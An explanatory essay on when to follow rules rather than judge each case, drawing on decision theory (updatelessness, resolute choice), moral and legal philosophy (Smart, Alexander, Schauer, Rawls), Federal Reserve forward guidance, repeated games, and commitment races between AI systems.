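Suppose a driver's trip takes 37 minutes if he drives carefully every day and 40 if he drives fast every day, because other drivers treat him according to how he usually drives. He tests the two styles by tossing a coin each morning for several months. The other drivers see that he is careful only half the time, and he records 41 minutes on careful days and 36 on fast ones. He concludes that careful driving adds five minutes and gives it up, and soon the trip takes 40 minutes every day. Continuing the same trial would only make him more confident in the wrong conclusion. He would have to compare a season of careful driving with a season of fast driving, so that the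 others had time to change their opinion of him.

This mistake doesn't always count against choosing case by case. If the others judge him by his last 100 days, one careful day saves him 0.08 minutes on each of the next 100, a total of eight minutes. That is more than the five minutes he loses by driving carefully that day, so a case-by-case chooser who counted the later effects would also drive carefully. The daily trial leaves out these effects because it counts only the time saved or lost on the day itself. If the others could tell his general driving style at a glance, without relying on his record, a single careful day would save him no time later, and only a comparison of policies would favour careful driving.

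Bell and colleagues proved a related result in 2021, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises. It concerns programs that learn by trial and error, estimating the value of each act and coming to prefer the act with the highest estimate. Where the rewards can depend directly on the learner's policy, such a learner can settle on a policy only if the policy is *ratifiable*, meaning roughly that no other act looks better to someone already following it. The learner may therefore never settle on the best policy. If the man counts only each day's minutes, always driving carefully isn't ratifiable, because a fast day would then take 32 minutes instead of 37. He would abandon careful driving even if he had started with it.

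### Objections to updateless reasoning

The most direct complaint is that an updateless chooser sometimes takes less money while knowing for certain that more is available. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. If you can see the $1 million, taking both boxes gives you $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more than you get by leaving the smaller box. Schwarz thinks it is rational to take both, although he grants that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million and most people who take both leave with $1,000.

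Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply that we should measure a way of choosing by how well people who choose that way do. Both sides can agree that it pays to be the sort of person who takes one box. Schwarz describes two steps from there to a new theory of rational choice. The first is to recommend turning oneself into someone who takes one box without thinking. The second is to say that such a person needn't act blindly and can choose an act because people disposed to it do well. The second step needs its own defence, since a disposition can be worth having even if some of the acts it leads to are mistakes. Defenders can point to actual people who got rich in the transparent version, but after a single mugging that lands tails, they can point only to people who are $100 poorer.

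It is also hard to decide whose beliefs should determine the policy. In a LessWrong discussion of *counterfactual mugging*, one contributor invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability *q* and Omega otherwise. Being disposed to pay is worth $4,950 × (1 − *q*), and being disposed to refuse is worth $10,000 × *q*, so paying is the better policy only if *q* is below about 33 per cent.

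If Omega then appears and asks for $100, you know that you haven't met No-mega. An updateless chooser must still use the earlier odds, so two people who now know the same things may have to act differently because they once disagreed about No-mega. With ordinary learning, that disagreement would no longer matter. It is also unclear how far back an updateless chooser should go. A comment on *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* considers going "all the way" and setting aside much that people have learned, which could greatly change what they should do.

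Even someone with settled beliefs has to decide how much to think before choosing a policy. Suppose that Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin, and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. Before calculating the digit, you think odd and even are equally likely, so the best policy is to pay. Once you work out that the digit is odd, paying looks like a loss. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Abram Demski suggests thinking for a short time, then choosing a policy and letting it determine how to use whatever you work out later. If the digit is too hard to calculate in that time, you adopt the policy of paying and keep to it.

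The length of the first stage is hard to set. A person who chooses a policy too early may choose a silly one because they haven't yet thought about what is likely, but if they wait too long, they may already know the digit. Demski called the method a "dirty trick" and offered no principle for setting the length. In a comment on the post, Martín Soto argued that no general solution is possible, because a person can know which information to ignore only if they have already examined it or were lucky enough to start with the right beliefs. A person can still choose a length that works for the problems they usually meet, much as the buyer settled on three rounds of thought without proving that three was best.

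Some of the disagreement may be about what question the theory answers. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes renaming the whole approach "commitment theory" and no longer presenting it as a rival to causal and evidential decision theory. Those theories are about which act to choose, while commitment theory would be about which commitments to make. In a reply to a reader, Elias Schmied describes it as basically a different framing of updatelessness, and says whether to be updateless is a separate question from whether to reason causally or evidentially.

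The new name makes it easier to see why a causal chooser might approve of the policy of paying Omega and still refuse to pay. It also makes part of the problem about how people make commitments, since they may race to commit before others do. But the person in Nesov's example has made no commitment and has just learned that the coin landed tails. The new name doesn't settle whether that person should act as if they had made one.

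## Whether to keep a rule when the case speaks against it

The person in Nesov's example had adopted no rule before Omega asked for the $100, but someone who has adopted a rule can still wonder whether to follow it. Suppose a teacher never accepts late essays. Her students know this, so nearly all start early and finish on time. In her last week before retiring, she is offered an essay one day late by a student who is about to move abroad. If she accepts it, he will get a mark he badly needs, and nobody else will find out.

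The argument for accepting the essay has four premises:

1. Refusing late essays is the best rule for the series.
2. In this instance, accepting the essay would do better.
3. The teacher knows this.
4. It is rational to do what one knows to be better.

It follows that she should accept the essay. But suppose she had always reasoned this way. Students who knew her well would have guessed that she made private exceptions, and some would have started late, hoping for one. She would have lost the benefit of the rule, although each exception seemed right when she made it.

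People who argue about an exception often disagree about one of the first three premises. Premise 3 was false for many recruiters who overrode the hiring test, because they only thought they had found an exception. Premise 2 is false if accepting the essay has drawbacks that the teacher has overlooked. Premise 1 may mean only that no equally simple rule does better, in which case a longer rule that includes the exception might do better. It is harder to decide what to do when all three premises are true.

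### Breaking the rule

Smart (1956) argued in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* that if following a rule gives the best result in 99 per cent of cases, the rule is a good bet for anyone who lacks the time to work out the consequences or can't be impartial about them. But he thought it monstrous for someone to obey the rule if they have worked out the consequences, fully trust the calculation and know that breaking the rule would prevent some misery, and he called such obedience "superstitious rule-worship".

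He compared such a person to a sailor with a slightly unreliable almanack. Suppose its tables give the ship's correct position 99 times in 100, while a long calculation from the astronomical data is always right. A sailor with no time to calculate should use the tables, but one who has calculated a different answer would be foolish to ignore it. Smart added that the tables might still be the better guide if the sailor was likely to make a mistake in the calculation. For example, if the calculation goes wrong 3 times in 100, independently of errors in the tables, the two methods will disagree on about 39 positions in every 1,000, and the tables will be right on about 30 of those.

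A defender of the teacher's rule might say that because refusing late essays is usually best, the teacher has a reason to refuse this one. Smart replied that one might as well pick a man to play for Australia because all his brothers had done so. The brothers' record may be evidence if the selectors have never seen him play, but it can't outweigh knowing that he plays badly.

Smart also discussed a secret promise. A friend dying on a desert island asks him to give a fortune to a jockey club, and he agrees. After his rescue, he could give the money to a hospital instead, which would do more good with it, and nobody would know. Smart held that he ought to give it to the hospital, though he was fairly sure that he would keep the promise. He also thought that anyone who found out would be right to condemn him for breaking it, because condemning people who break promises is a useful way to discourage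 them.

But the promise could reassure the friend only if he expected Smart to keep it. If he had known how Smart would reason after the rescue, he would have had little reason to trust him. People who openly follow Smart's advice therefore lose some of the benefit of making promises that nobody can check. Philosophers disagree about whether trust would break down if everyone decided case by case what was best overall. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), Brad Hooker names three who thought it would and two who thought it would survive.

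### The gap

Smart thought that people should usually keep their promises, should break one when that is best, and may then deserve no praise for it. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander thought that any plausible legal system puts people in a similar position. In *The Gap* (1991), he argued that it can be right to make a rule without an exception and also right to break it. Rule-makers may leave an exception out because people would misapply it too often. But that does not give someone who has correctly identified an exception a reason to follow the rule. Officials may still have good reason to punish her, to deter others who would get it wrong. The gap is the difference between what people have reason to do and what they have reason to make their rules require.

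Alexander argued that even if people are too fallible to judge single cases, they may still be fit to make rules, because rule-makers may have more expertise or be choosing in better conditions. For instance, a head teacher who sets a deadline policy in August doesn't have a tearful student in the room.

Rewriting the rule doesn't remove the gap. Suppose the school tells teachers to refuse late essays unless the reasons for accepting outweigh the reasons for refusing, including the value of having a rule. Alexander pointed out that such a rule undermines itself, because each teacher is back to judging every case on its merits. The school could instead let a teacher accept a late essay only if the good outweighs the harm by at least 10 units. But if the good outweighs the harm by only 4, she must refuse, although accepting would be better.

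Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, argued that an institution can have good reason to demand obedience even from people who have no good reason to obey, which he called the asymmetry of authority. Suppose judges make six mistakes in 1,000 cases when bound by a rule and ten when free to do what they think best. Whoever designs the court should bind them, and a judge who points to one of the six mistakes hasn't shown that the rule is a bad one. Schauer can therefore grant, for the sake of argument, that each judge ought to do what she thinks best, and still maintain that the designer ought to hold her to the rule.

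The designer could punish every breach of the rule, but people find it hard to punish someone whose decision turned out well. Schauer suggested punishing only mistaken breaches, but severely. If a judge gains 1 from a justified breach and loses 9 from a mistaken one, she will break the rule only when she is more than 90 per cent sure that the breach is justified. Alexander objected that this might still allow too many unjustified breaches, and that it punishes people for honest mistakes. The first objection is serious, because a judge who overrates her judgement will often feel more than 90 per cent sure, and such judges are a large part of the reason for having the rule.

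An authority can't avoid the problem by offering its rules as advice. *The Deceptive Nature of Rules* gives the example of an authority that announces "stop at intersections" and adds that this is just its well-informed opinion. Drivers would still use their own judgment at each intersection and sometimes decide not to stop. Alexander and Sherwin later argued in a book that the gap between rules and morality can't be bridged. *Comments on Larry Alexander* suggests that the problem is starker in theory than in practice, and Katz and Sandroni (2018), in *Larry Alexander and "the Gap"*, thought the gap might yet be closed.

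Schauer's argument works best when one person makes the rule and another applies it. He thought rules have little or no role when the same person does both, as the retiring teacher does. But he also said that someone who fears underestimating her own errors might reasonably prevent herself in advance from weighing each case. This helps if she can bind herself, but if she can't, and she knows that breaking the rule would be better, she still has to decide whether premise 4 is true.

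### Keeping to a plan one has adopted

According to MacIntosh (2013), the standard view before David Gauthier's work was that an act is rational if it has the highest expected utility, and an intention is rational if it is an intention to do such an act. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, objected that people who accept this kind of theory can treat a rule only as a "maxim", and so have to settle for second best. He and Gauthier both rejected premise 4 and defended resolute choice, but for different reasons.

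McClennen appeals to the person's interests both when he makes the plan and when he carries it out. The footballer who decides afresh each evening drinks on all ten. Valued on the first evening, that is worth 90.3 to him, while staying sober on all ten is worth 107.5. Even while he is tempted, he would rather have the sober series than the one he will get by always giving in. Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* reports McClennen's view that this gives the later self an incentive to respect the earlier self's decision. The plan also saves the resources he would otherwise use to bind himself, which he wants to save at both times.

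This incentive disappears for the last two evenings, when drinking on both is worth 62.5 to the tempted footballer and staying sober on both is worth 58.2. If he foresees that he will drink on those evenings, he has no such incentive to stay sober on the eighth either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier evening, back to the first. McClennen's argument is more convincing when the series has no known end.

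McClennen holds that adopting the plan shapes what the footballer prefers when he reaches the pub. Gauthier allows that the footballer may still prefer the drink, but holds that this preference doesn't settle what it is rational to do. The footballer has reason to carry out the plan if adopting it and carrying it out is better than not adopting it.

In a 1994 paper, Gauthier limited this claim. He held that a person should carry out a plan only if doing so will leave them better off than if they had never adopted it. Drinking the toxin passes this test because the prize far outweighs the illness, but carrying out a threat that has failed usually doesn't.

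Suppose the house buyer, who would pay up to $20,000, could get the house for $18,000 by ordinary bargaining, a gain of $2,000. He resolves instead to walk away from any price above $16,000, and he thinks the seller will give in nine times out of ten. His expected gain from the threat is 0.9 × $4,000 = $3,600. But if the seller holds out for $18,000, walking away leaves the buyer $2,000 worse off than if he had never made the threat. Under Gauthier's earlier view he should walk away, and under the later one he should buy the house. The later view also implies that someone who had resolved to pay Omega should refuse after the coin landed tails.

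Under the later view, people don't have to carry out ruinous threats, but their threats are also less useful. A seller who knows that the buyer follows this view will hold out, and the buyer will lose the $3,600 prospect. Gauthier's earlier view keeps that prospect, but the buyer then has to walk away from a house he wants at a price he is willing to pay.

Critics of both versions object that a reason to adopt a plan need not be a reason to carry it out, which is Alexander's gap within a single person. As with the transparent boxes, being disposed to do something may benefit a person even if doing it is a mistake.

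Neither version supports the sailor who trusts the almanack over a calculation he knows is right. In the toxin puzzle, a person gets the money because of what they are going to do in the afternoon. Nothing the sailor has gained depends on whether he will stick to the tables, so he is choosing a wrong position for his ship. Smart's charge of rule worship applies to him even if resolute choice is sometimes rational.

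### Regret, and judging a stretch of time

Michael Bratman accepted a narrower exception to premise 4. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), he considers someone who values both pleasant dinners and productive work afterwards. Suppose her rule is to drink one glass of wine, but at the table she would rather have a second. Bratman thinks she should keep to the rule if she expects that she would later be glad to have kept it and would regret having broken it. If she drank the second glass, she would be too sleepy to work by ten o'clock and would regret it, so she has reason to refuse it. The same condition explains why Bratman thought it rational not to drink the toxin.

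It isn't obvious why her ranking at ten o'clock should count for more than her ranking at dinner, since both are hers. One answer is that the wish for a second glass passes quickly, while she values her work before dinner, after dinner and on most other days. That supports Bratman's condition when a temptation is brief, but supports it less when someone's preferences have changed for good.

Bratman's condition also gives no reason to keep a rule if no single breach does any harm. Tenenbaum and Raffman objected that the self-torturer may have nothing to regret if he goes one setting further. If premise 2 is true, the retiring teacher will not regret accepting the late essay either. So Bratman can explain why the diner should keep her rule, but his condition gives the teacher no reason to keep hers.

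Sergio Tenenbaum, who wrote about the self-torturer with Diana Raffman, judges rationality over stretches of time as well as at each moment. Suppose the teacher wants her classes to be punctual but also wants to be kind. Accepting one late essay is compatible with both aims, but accepting every late essay isn't. On Tenenbaum's view, she can act irrationally over the year without doing anything irrational on any particular day. He can therefore allow her to break the rule this time without approving of her breaking it every time.

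The teacher may find it hard to know when she has to stop making exceptions. If it is permissible to accept each essay, she can say the same about the next one. Tenenbaum can treat her like the writer with the Sunday paper, who must work often enough but may work at any time. On this view it is rational for her to keep the rule, but she isn't required to keep it today. A definite number, such as two exceptions a term, would be more help in deciding what to do with the essay on her desk, even though the number would be partly arbitrary.

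### Rule worship in ethics

Rule consequentialists, like rule utilitarians, judge acts by rules and rules by their consequences. They seem open to Smart's charge, because they must sometimes tell people to follow a rule when breaking it would do more good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers that the best set of rules includes a rule to prevent disasters, even if that means breaking other rules. Someone may therefore lie to save a life, but not to make things only slightly better.

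This deals with Smart's most alarming cases, but in cases just short of disaster, a rule consequentialist must still knowingly choose the worse result. Critics find this incoherent. If the rules are correct because of the good they do, refusing to judge acts in the same way seems "rather arbitrary", a phrase *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* quotes from the philosopher Eric Wiland.

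Hooker replies that rule consequentialists need not be committed to producing as much good as possible. Their basic aim may be to act in ways they can defend impartially, and they may think the best way to do this is to follow rules chosen for their consequences. He concedes that this reply is weaker if the argument for the theory starts from a commitment to good consequences. *The Rule Worship and Idealization Objections Revisited and Resisted* gives a related reply, which bases the theory on a view about what morality is for.

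Hooker's reply removes the contradiction for someone who has this aim. It helps the teacher less, because she adopted her rule only for the punctual essays and good marks it produced. If she keeps it now because it is impartially defensible, she has a new reason for it, but she hasn't shown that its results over the series are a reason to refuse this essay.

### Adding exceptions until the rule disappears

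Critics have also argued that a rule can't be the best one over many cases and still give the wrong answer in one of them, an argument the philosopher David Lyons developed in 1965. Suppose a teacher refuses late essays, but accepting them would be better in some kind of case. Then "refuse late essays, except in cases of that kind" is a better rule. She can keep adding exceptions wherever they improve the results, until the rule requires exactly what she would have chosen case by case. *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism* (Card, 2007) describes the resulting dilemma for rule consequentialists, whose theory seems either to collapse into judging each act separately or to be inconsistent.

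The argument is sound for the driver with the parking meter, as long as he is never wrong about when the warden has left. Adding the exception saves him money, and nobody else behaves differently because of it. Schauer called Lyons's point "correct and beside the point", because it assumes that people following a rule can make it as specific as they like when they act, in which case the rule doesn't restrict them.

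One way the argument fails is that people misjudge exceptions. "Accept the essay whenever that is really better" would be an excellent rule if teachers could follow it, but they can only follow "accept the essay whenever that seems better". If they are often wrong, the second rule can have worse results than always refusing. The override calculation for the applicant test and similar rules shows when that happens.

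The argument can also fail when nobody makes a mistake, because other people respond to the rule. Suppose the teacher has 100 students. Under the strict rule, they all start early, but two fall ill in the last week and lose 10 marks each for not finishing, a total loss of 20 marks. The teacher then accepts late essays from anyone too ill to finish. Forty students now start late because they know an illness in the last week would excuse them. Their rushed essays each lose one mark, a total loss of 40. The teacher has identified every illness correctly, and each extension helped the student who got it, but the class has lost twice as many marks as before.

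If she can check when students began, a better rule is to accept late essays only from those who started early and then fell ill. Everyone then has a reason to start early, and nobody who does so loses marks through illness. But following this rule still differs from choosing case by case. When a student who started late falls ill, accepting his essay would help him, and refusing it can't make him start any earlier. The best rule still requires her to refuse, because an exception for students like him would make the rule worse by leading others to start late.

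Complicated rules are also harder to teach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares a simple code worth *n* once people have accepted it with a more demanding one worth *n* + 5. If getting people to accept them subtracts 1 from the value of the simple code and 7 from the value of the other, their net values are *n* − 1 and *n* − 2, so the simple code is better. It will sometimes give a worse result than the demanding one would, but preventing those results would lose more value than it gained.

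### Justifying a practice and justifying an act

Rawls defended utilitarianism against a well-known objection by considering how people would respond to a rule. The philosopher E. F. Carritt had argued that if a cruel crime became common and the police could catch nobody, a utilitarian would have to approve of hanging an innocent man whom everyone believed guilty. Rawls asked who would have the authority to decide this. He imagined an institution called "telishment", in which senior officials may convict an innocent person whenever they think it will benefit society.

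Citizens living under telishment wouldn't know whether a convicted man was guilty, or whether they would be punished next. Punishment deters people by attaching a penalty to crime, and under telishment that penalty would depend much less on what a person had done. It would also be hard to stop officials from abusing their power. Rawls concluded that utilitarians would almost certainly reject the institution. Utilitarians can justify the practice of punishment by its consequences, while a judge justifies each sentence by its rules.

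He applied the same distinction to promises. Someone whose only excuse for breaking a promise is that doing so was best on the whole has misunderstood what promising is. If the practice allowed that excuse, making promises would be pointless. The practice may still release people from a promise when keeping it would have extremely severe consequences, but that exception is much narrower than a general permission to weigh each case.

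Rawls's distinction explains why a judge can't openly cite the public good as a reason to convict an innocent man. It doesn't fully answer Smart, who asks whether to keep a secret promise to a dead friend at all, not whether he has an excuse to offer the friend for breaking it. Smart could accept that breaking the promise violates the rules of promising. Similarly, Rawls shows that telishment would be a bad institution, but not that one secret conviction, by an official who was certain never to repeat it, would have worse consequences than an acquittal. To reject that conviction, one must either doubt the official's certainty or hold that people shouldn't judge such acts by their consequences alone.

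### Which cases count as the same kind

The retiring teacher can classify the essay as a late essay, a late essay from a student who is moving abroad, or a late essay that she could accept in secret. Whether refusing is usually best depends on which category she considers. Schauer describes the choice between rules and case-by-case decisions as a matter of degree, in which the main question is how large the categories should be.

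Suppose that refusing was the right decision for 90 of the last 100 late essays. It was right for only three of the 12 students who had a letter from a hospital, and for 87 of the other 88. The rule "Refuse unless there is a hospital letter" would therefore have been right 87 + 9 = 96 times. The new grouping is better because a serious illness affects whether a student deserves more time, and the teacher can recognise the letter.

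She could keep dividing the cases. Suppose two of the three students with letters whom she should have refused had surnames beginning with M, and none of the other nine students with letters did. Refusing students with M surnames, even those with letters, would have improved her record to 98. But she has no reason to expect this to work next year. As the groups get smaller, each average rests on fewer cases, and it becomes easier to find differences that arose by chance. A useful grouping needs a feature likely to make the same difference again.

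When people respond to a rule, an exception they can't distinguish from leniency may damage the rule as much as leniency would. If the hospital letters are confidential, students may notice only that the teacher accepted 12 late essays. They may conclude that she is lenient and start their essays late, even though she followed her rule every time. She could prevent this by announcing that she accepts late essays only with a hospital letter.

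This also affects the essay she receives in her last week. She could describe it so narrowly that it was the only one of its kind, but then the average for that group would just be the result of this one case. Accepting the essay damages the rule only if her students could have foreseen the exception. If they could have predicted that she would become lenient just before retiring, some would have started late that year, and she would have done better with a rule that covered her last week too.

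## How rigid rules lead to bad outcomes

The retiring teacher at least asked whether her rule suited the essay in front of her. People who follow a rule without asking whether it fits can do harm, even if the rule was good when they adopted it. They may apply it to a case it was never meant for, or keep it after conditions have changed. A mistake may trigger it, or it may conflict with someone else's rule. There are remedies, but each weakens the rule a little.

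### Cases outside the rule's range

One evening the driver finds a sign saying the street is closed and nobody can park there until morning. The driver loops round the block three times anyway and then uses the garage. This costs 3 × $2 + $15 = $21, instead of $15 for going straight to the garage.

The calculation behind the rule assumed that there was some chance of finding a space on every loop. On a closed street there is no chance, so the calculation doesn't apply.

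Like the professor's broken leg, the sign is rare, hard to misread and obviously relevant. The driver could add "if the street is open" to the rule without weakening it, since nobody is tempted to imagine a sign. Other exceptions are easier to abuse. For example, if the teacher says that her deadline applies only in normal circumstances, some students will decide that their own circumstances are unusual enough to excuse them.

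Nobody can list in advance every case that a rule doesn't fit. In *Monetary Policy Strategies*, Flood and Isard (1988) observed that central banks can learn how to respond to frequent events and write the response into a rule. Events like the oil price rises of the 1970s are too rare for this, and waiting to understand them fully may do great harm. Flood and Isard therefore favoured combining a simple rule, which the public can check, with some discretion.

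### The Federal Reserve's promise of low rates

A rule can also stop working well when conditions change. By 2020, US inflation had been below the Federal Reserve's goal of 2 per cent for most of a decade, and interest rates were so low that the Fed had little room to cut them in a recession. According to the Federal Reserve (2025), its policy committee first adopted a framework statement in 2012 and first reviewed it publicly in 2019 and 2020. Under the new statement of August 2020, the committee would aim for inflation slightly above 2 per cent for some time after a period of low inflation. It would also respond only to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum, so low unemployment would no longer be a sufficient reason to raise rates.

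In September 2020 the committee said it expected to keep its interest rate near zero until employment had reached its maximum and inflation had risen to 2 per cent and was on track to exceed that moderately for some time. A promise like this can help a weak economy at once, because long-term loans become cheaper when lenders expect low rates to last. But once the economy recovers, the central bank may prefer to raise rates early, so the promise works only if people believe the bank will keep it.

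The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee had said it would raise its interest rate only when all its conditions were met. In April 2021 consumer prices were 4.2 per cent higher than a year earlier, but unemployment was still about 6 per cent, so the conditions were not all met. By December inflation had reached 7 per cent and unemployment had fallen to about 4 per cent. The committee first raised its rate in March 2022, and inflation peaked at 9.1 per cent in June. The committee had designed the conditions to avoid raising rates too early, and included no separate trigger for raising them if inflation went far above 2 per cent while employment was still recovering.

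The employment condition was also hard to apply. The Federal Reserve's *2025 Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy* describes estimates of maximum employment as uncertain and subject to revision, and gives this as a reason for not setting a fixed goal for employment.

The committee adopted that statement in August 2025. *The FOMC's new policy strategy statement is an improvement* welcomed the removal of what it considered three mistakes from 2020: the plan to make up for low inflation but not for high inflation, the focus on an economy with low inflation and low interest rates, and the wording about shortfalls.

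Employ America, a group that campaigns for full employment, defended the wording about shortfalls in its *2025 Framework Update Reaction* (2025). It argued that the wording had corrected earlier failures of Fed policy and was instrumental in the rapid recovery from the 2020 recession. It reported that Fed chair Jerome Powell had cited "communications challenges" as the reason for removing the wording. The committee kept part of the idea, since it still accepts in its new statement that employment may sometimes exceed current estimates of its maximum without necessarily causing inflation.

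It is hard to tell how much the Fed's promise contributed to the inflation. The committee had said it would adjust its policy if risks emerged, so it was free to act sooner. It also expected inflation to fall without higher rates, and a central bank with the same forecast might also have waited if it had decided case by case. The Bank of England raised its rate three months before the Fed, and British inflation still passed 11 per cent. However, Britain was more exposed to the rise in gas prices. The promise probably made it easier to justify waiting in 2021, but it is unlikely to explain most of the inflation, which affected many countries at once.

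### When a mistake sets off the rule

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who follows *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The rule did very well in computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Suppose each player gets 3 points when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Two tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes get 3 points each in every round.

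Now suppose that player A defects by mistake in round 2.

| Round | A | B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

After one mistake, A and B take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round until one of them makes another mistake. In round 6, under the rule, A should defect and B should cooperate. If A cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. If B defects by mistake, both keep defecting, for 1 point each per round, until the next mistake.

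Suppose that each player makes a mistake in one move in 100. Any mistake by one player ends the current phase, whether the players were cooperating, alternating or both defecting, so each phase lasts about 50 rounds on average. Every second phase is an alternating one, and the others are equally likely to be cooperation or mutual defection. In the long run the average is

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

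Making fewer mistakes doesn't raise this average. With one mistake in 1,000 moves, the phases last ten times as long, but the players spend the same share of their time in each. They benefit only if the game ends before the first mistake has done much harm.

The players can fix this by forgiving a third of defections at random, cooperating when tit-for-tat requires defection. After a mistake, the injured player then has a one-in-three chance in each round of forgiving and restoring cooperation. The run of defections lasts three rounds on average, including the round of the mistake, and with one mistake in 100 moves the average score rises to about 2.97.

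Forgiveness also makes deliberate defection more tempting. A player who defects once and then cooperates gains 2 points immediately. The other player retaliates two times in three, and the defector loses 3 points with each retaliation, so the average loss is also 2 points. If the players forgave more than a third of defections, a single defection would gain points on average. They also have to forgive unpredictably, because a player who knew which defection the other would forgive could defect on that occasion.

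### When two rigid rules meet

Forgiveness doesn't help if the first retaliation is a catastrophe. Suppose two countries each have a system that launches missiles automatically whenever its sensors report an attack, and each system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false report every year. A false report in either country would start a war, because the other country's system would respond to the launch. Over 50 years, the chance of war is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. If officers checked every report and stopped nine in ten false launches, the chance would fall to about 1 per cent. But an enemy might hope the officers would also stop a justified launch, which could weaken deterrence.

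Two rules can also conflict when nobody makes a mistake. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve. Suppose that if only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, neither gains anything, and if neither does, they crash and each loses 10. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can win, because the other driver then does better by swerving. Schelling's house buyer used the same tactic with his bet.

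The tactic is dangerous if both drivers can use it. Suppose each must decide whether to throw out the wheel before seeing what the other does, and both will swerve if both keep their wheels. If each throws out the wheel one time in ten, throwing it out yields an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. Keeping it yields 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1, so neither has a reason to change. They crash in one game out of 100, and each loses an average of 0.1 a game, whereas they would lose nothing if neither could remove the wheel.

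Kokotajlo (2019) described a wider version of this danger in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. He considered agents who judge acts only by their expected consequences, and so ignore whether someone created their present options maliciously. If another party has already made a binding threat, such an agent may give in because that now has the best consequences. Everyone then has a reason to commit before the others do.

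A chooser can commit sooner by thinking less. One who takes time to work out what the others will do may find that they have already committed, but one who commits at once may make a demand that the others have already bound themselves to refuse. Demski's method of choosing a policy early carries a similar risk. In *The Commitment Races problem*, the forum version of the post, Kokotajlo warned that committing too soon can be disastrous, and suggested that people building self-modifying AI systems might face this danger. He called his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held", but added in 2020 that he considered the problem one of the most important to think about.

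Foreseeing the disaster may not be enough for very intelligent choosers to avoid it, because the drivers in chicken also foresee the crash and still do no better by always keeping their steering wheels. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could avoid being influenced by the other side by not simulating it until after committing. In April 2025 the post's author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in this argument, but still thought the proposed solution might keep a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

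A simple bargaining policy can limit the damage from incompatible demands. Suppose two people are dividing $100, which they lose if they don't agree. One thinks $50 each is fair, but the other demands $60. Always accepting would reward the demand, while always refusing would leave both with nothing. If the first person accepts five times in six, the other gets $50 on average and gains nothing by asking for more. The first person would accept a demand for $51 about 98 times in 100, so a small disagreement seldom ruins the deal. The policy still sometimes loses the $100 when the two sincerely disagree about what is fair.

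The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* considers commitments that depend on other commitments. For instance, an AI system could commit to cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma only if the other side is committed to the same strategy. The agenda also warns that being able to commit could make conflict worse by letting both sides lock in incompatible demands.

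A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way people bargain that leaves every side at least as well off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. Making the crash less harmful in the game of chicken seems to qualify only if the drivers don't respond by taking more risks. If each driver lost 2 in a crash instead of 10, they would throw out their steering wheels half the time, and each would lose 0.5 a game on average instead of 0.1.

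### Escape clauses

An *escape clause* lets people set a rule aside in exceptional circumstances. The earlier inflation example had no shocks, so a government that could bind itself had no reason to want one. Suppose instead that its loss in a given year is

loss = π² + (1 + *s* + πᵉ − π)²,

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected and *s* is a shock to employment. The second term is the harm from low employment, which surprise inflation again reduces. In nine years out of ten *s* is 0, and in the tenth there is a crisis and *s* is 4. People form their expectations before they know which kind of year it will be.

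When the government is free to choose, it sets inflation at half of 1 + *s* + πᵉ. The table compares a rule of zero inflation without an escape clause, the same rule with one, and a free choice every year.

| | Expected inflation | Loss in an ordinary year | Loss in a crisis | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero inflation | 0 | 1.00 | 25.00 | 3.40 |
| Zero except in a crisis | 0.26 | 1.60 | 13.85 | 2.82 |
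| Free choice every year | 1.40 | 2.88 | 20.48 | 4.64 |

The escape clause greatly reduces the harm from a crisis, but it makes the government somewhat less credible. People know that inflation may rise, so they expect a little every year, and the loss in an ordinary year increases from 1.00 to 1.60.

The government must also confine its exceptions to crises. Suppose officials face a political penalty whenever they depart from zero inflation. If people expect exceptions only in a crisis, an exception reduces the loss by 0.80 in an ordinary year and by 13.85 in a crisis, so a penalty of 2 is enough to prevent exceptions in ordinary years. But if people expect an exception every year, they expect 1.4 per cent inflation, and an exception in an ordinary year then reduces the loss by 2.88. This is more than the penalty, so officials make an exception every year, as people expected. Even without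 counting the penalty, the average loss is then 4.64, which is higher than with no escape clause. A penalty of 5 would prevent this and still permit exceptions in a crisis.

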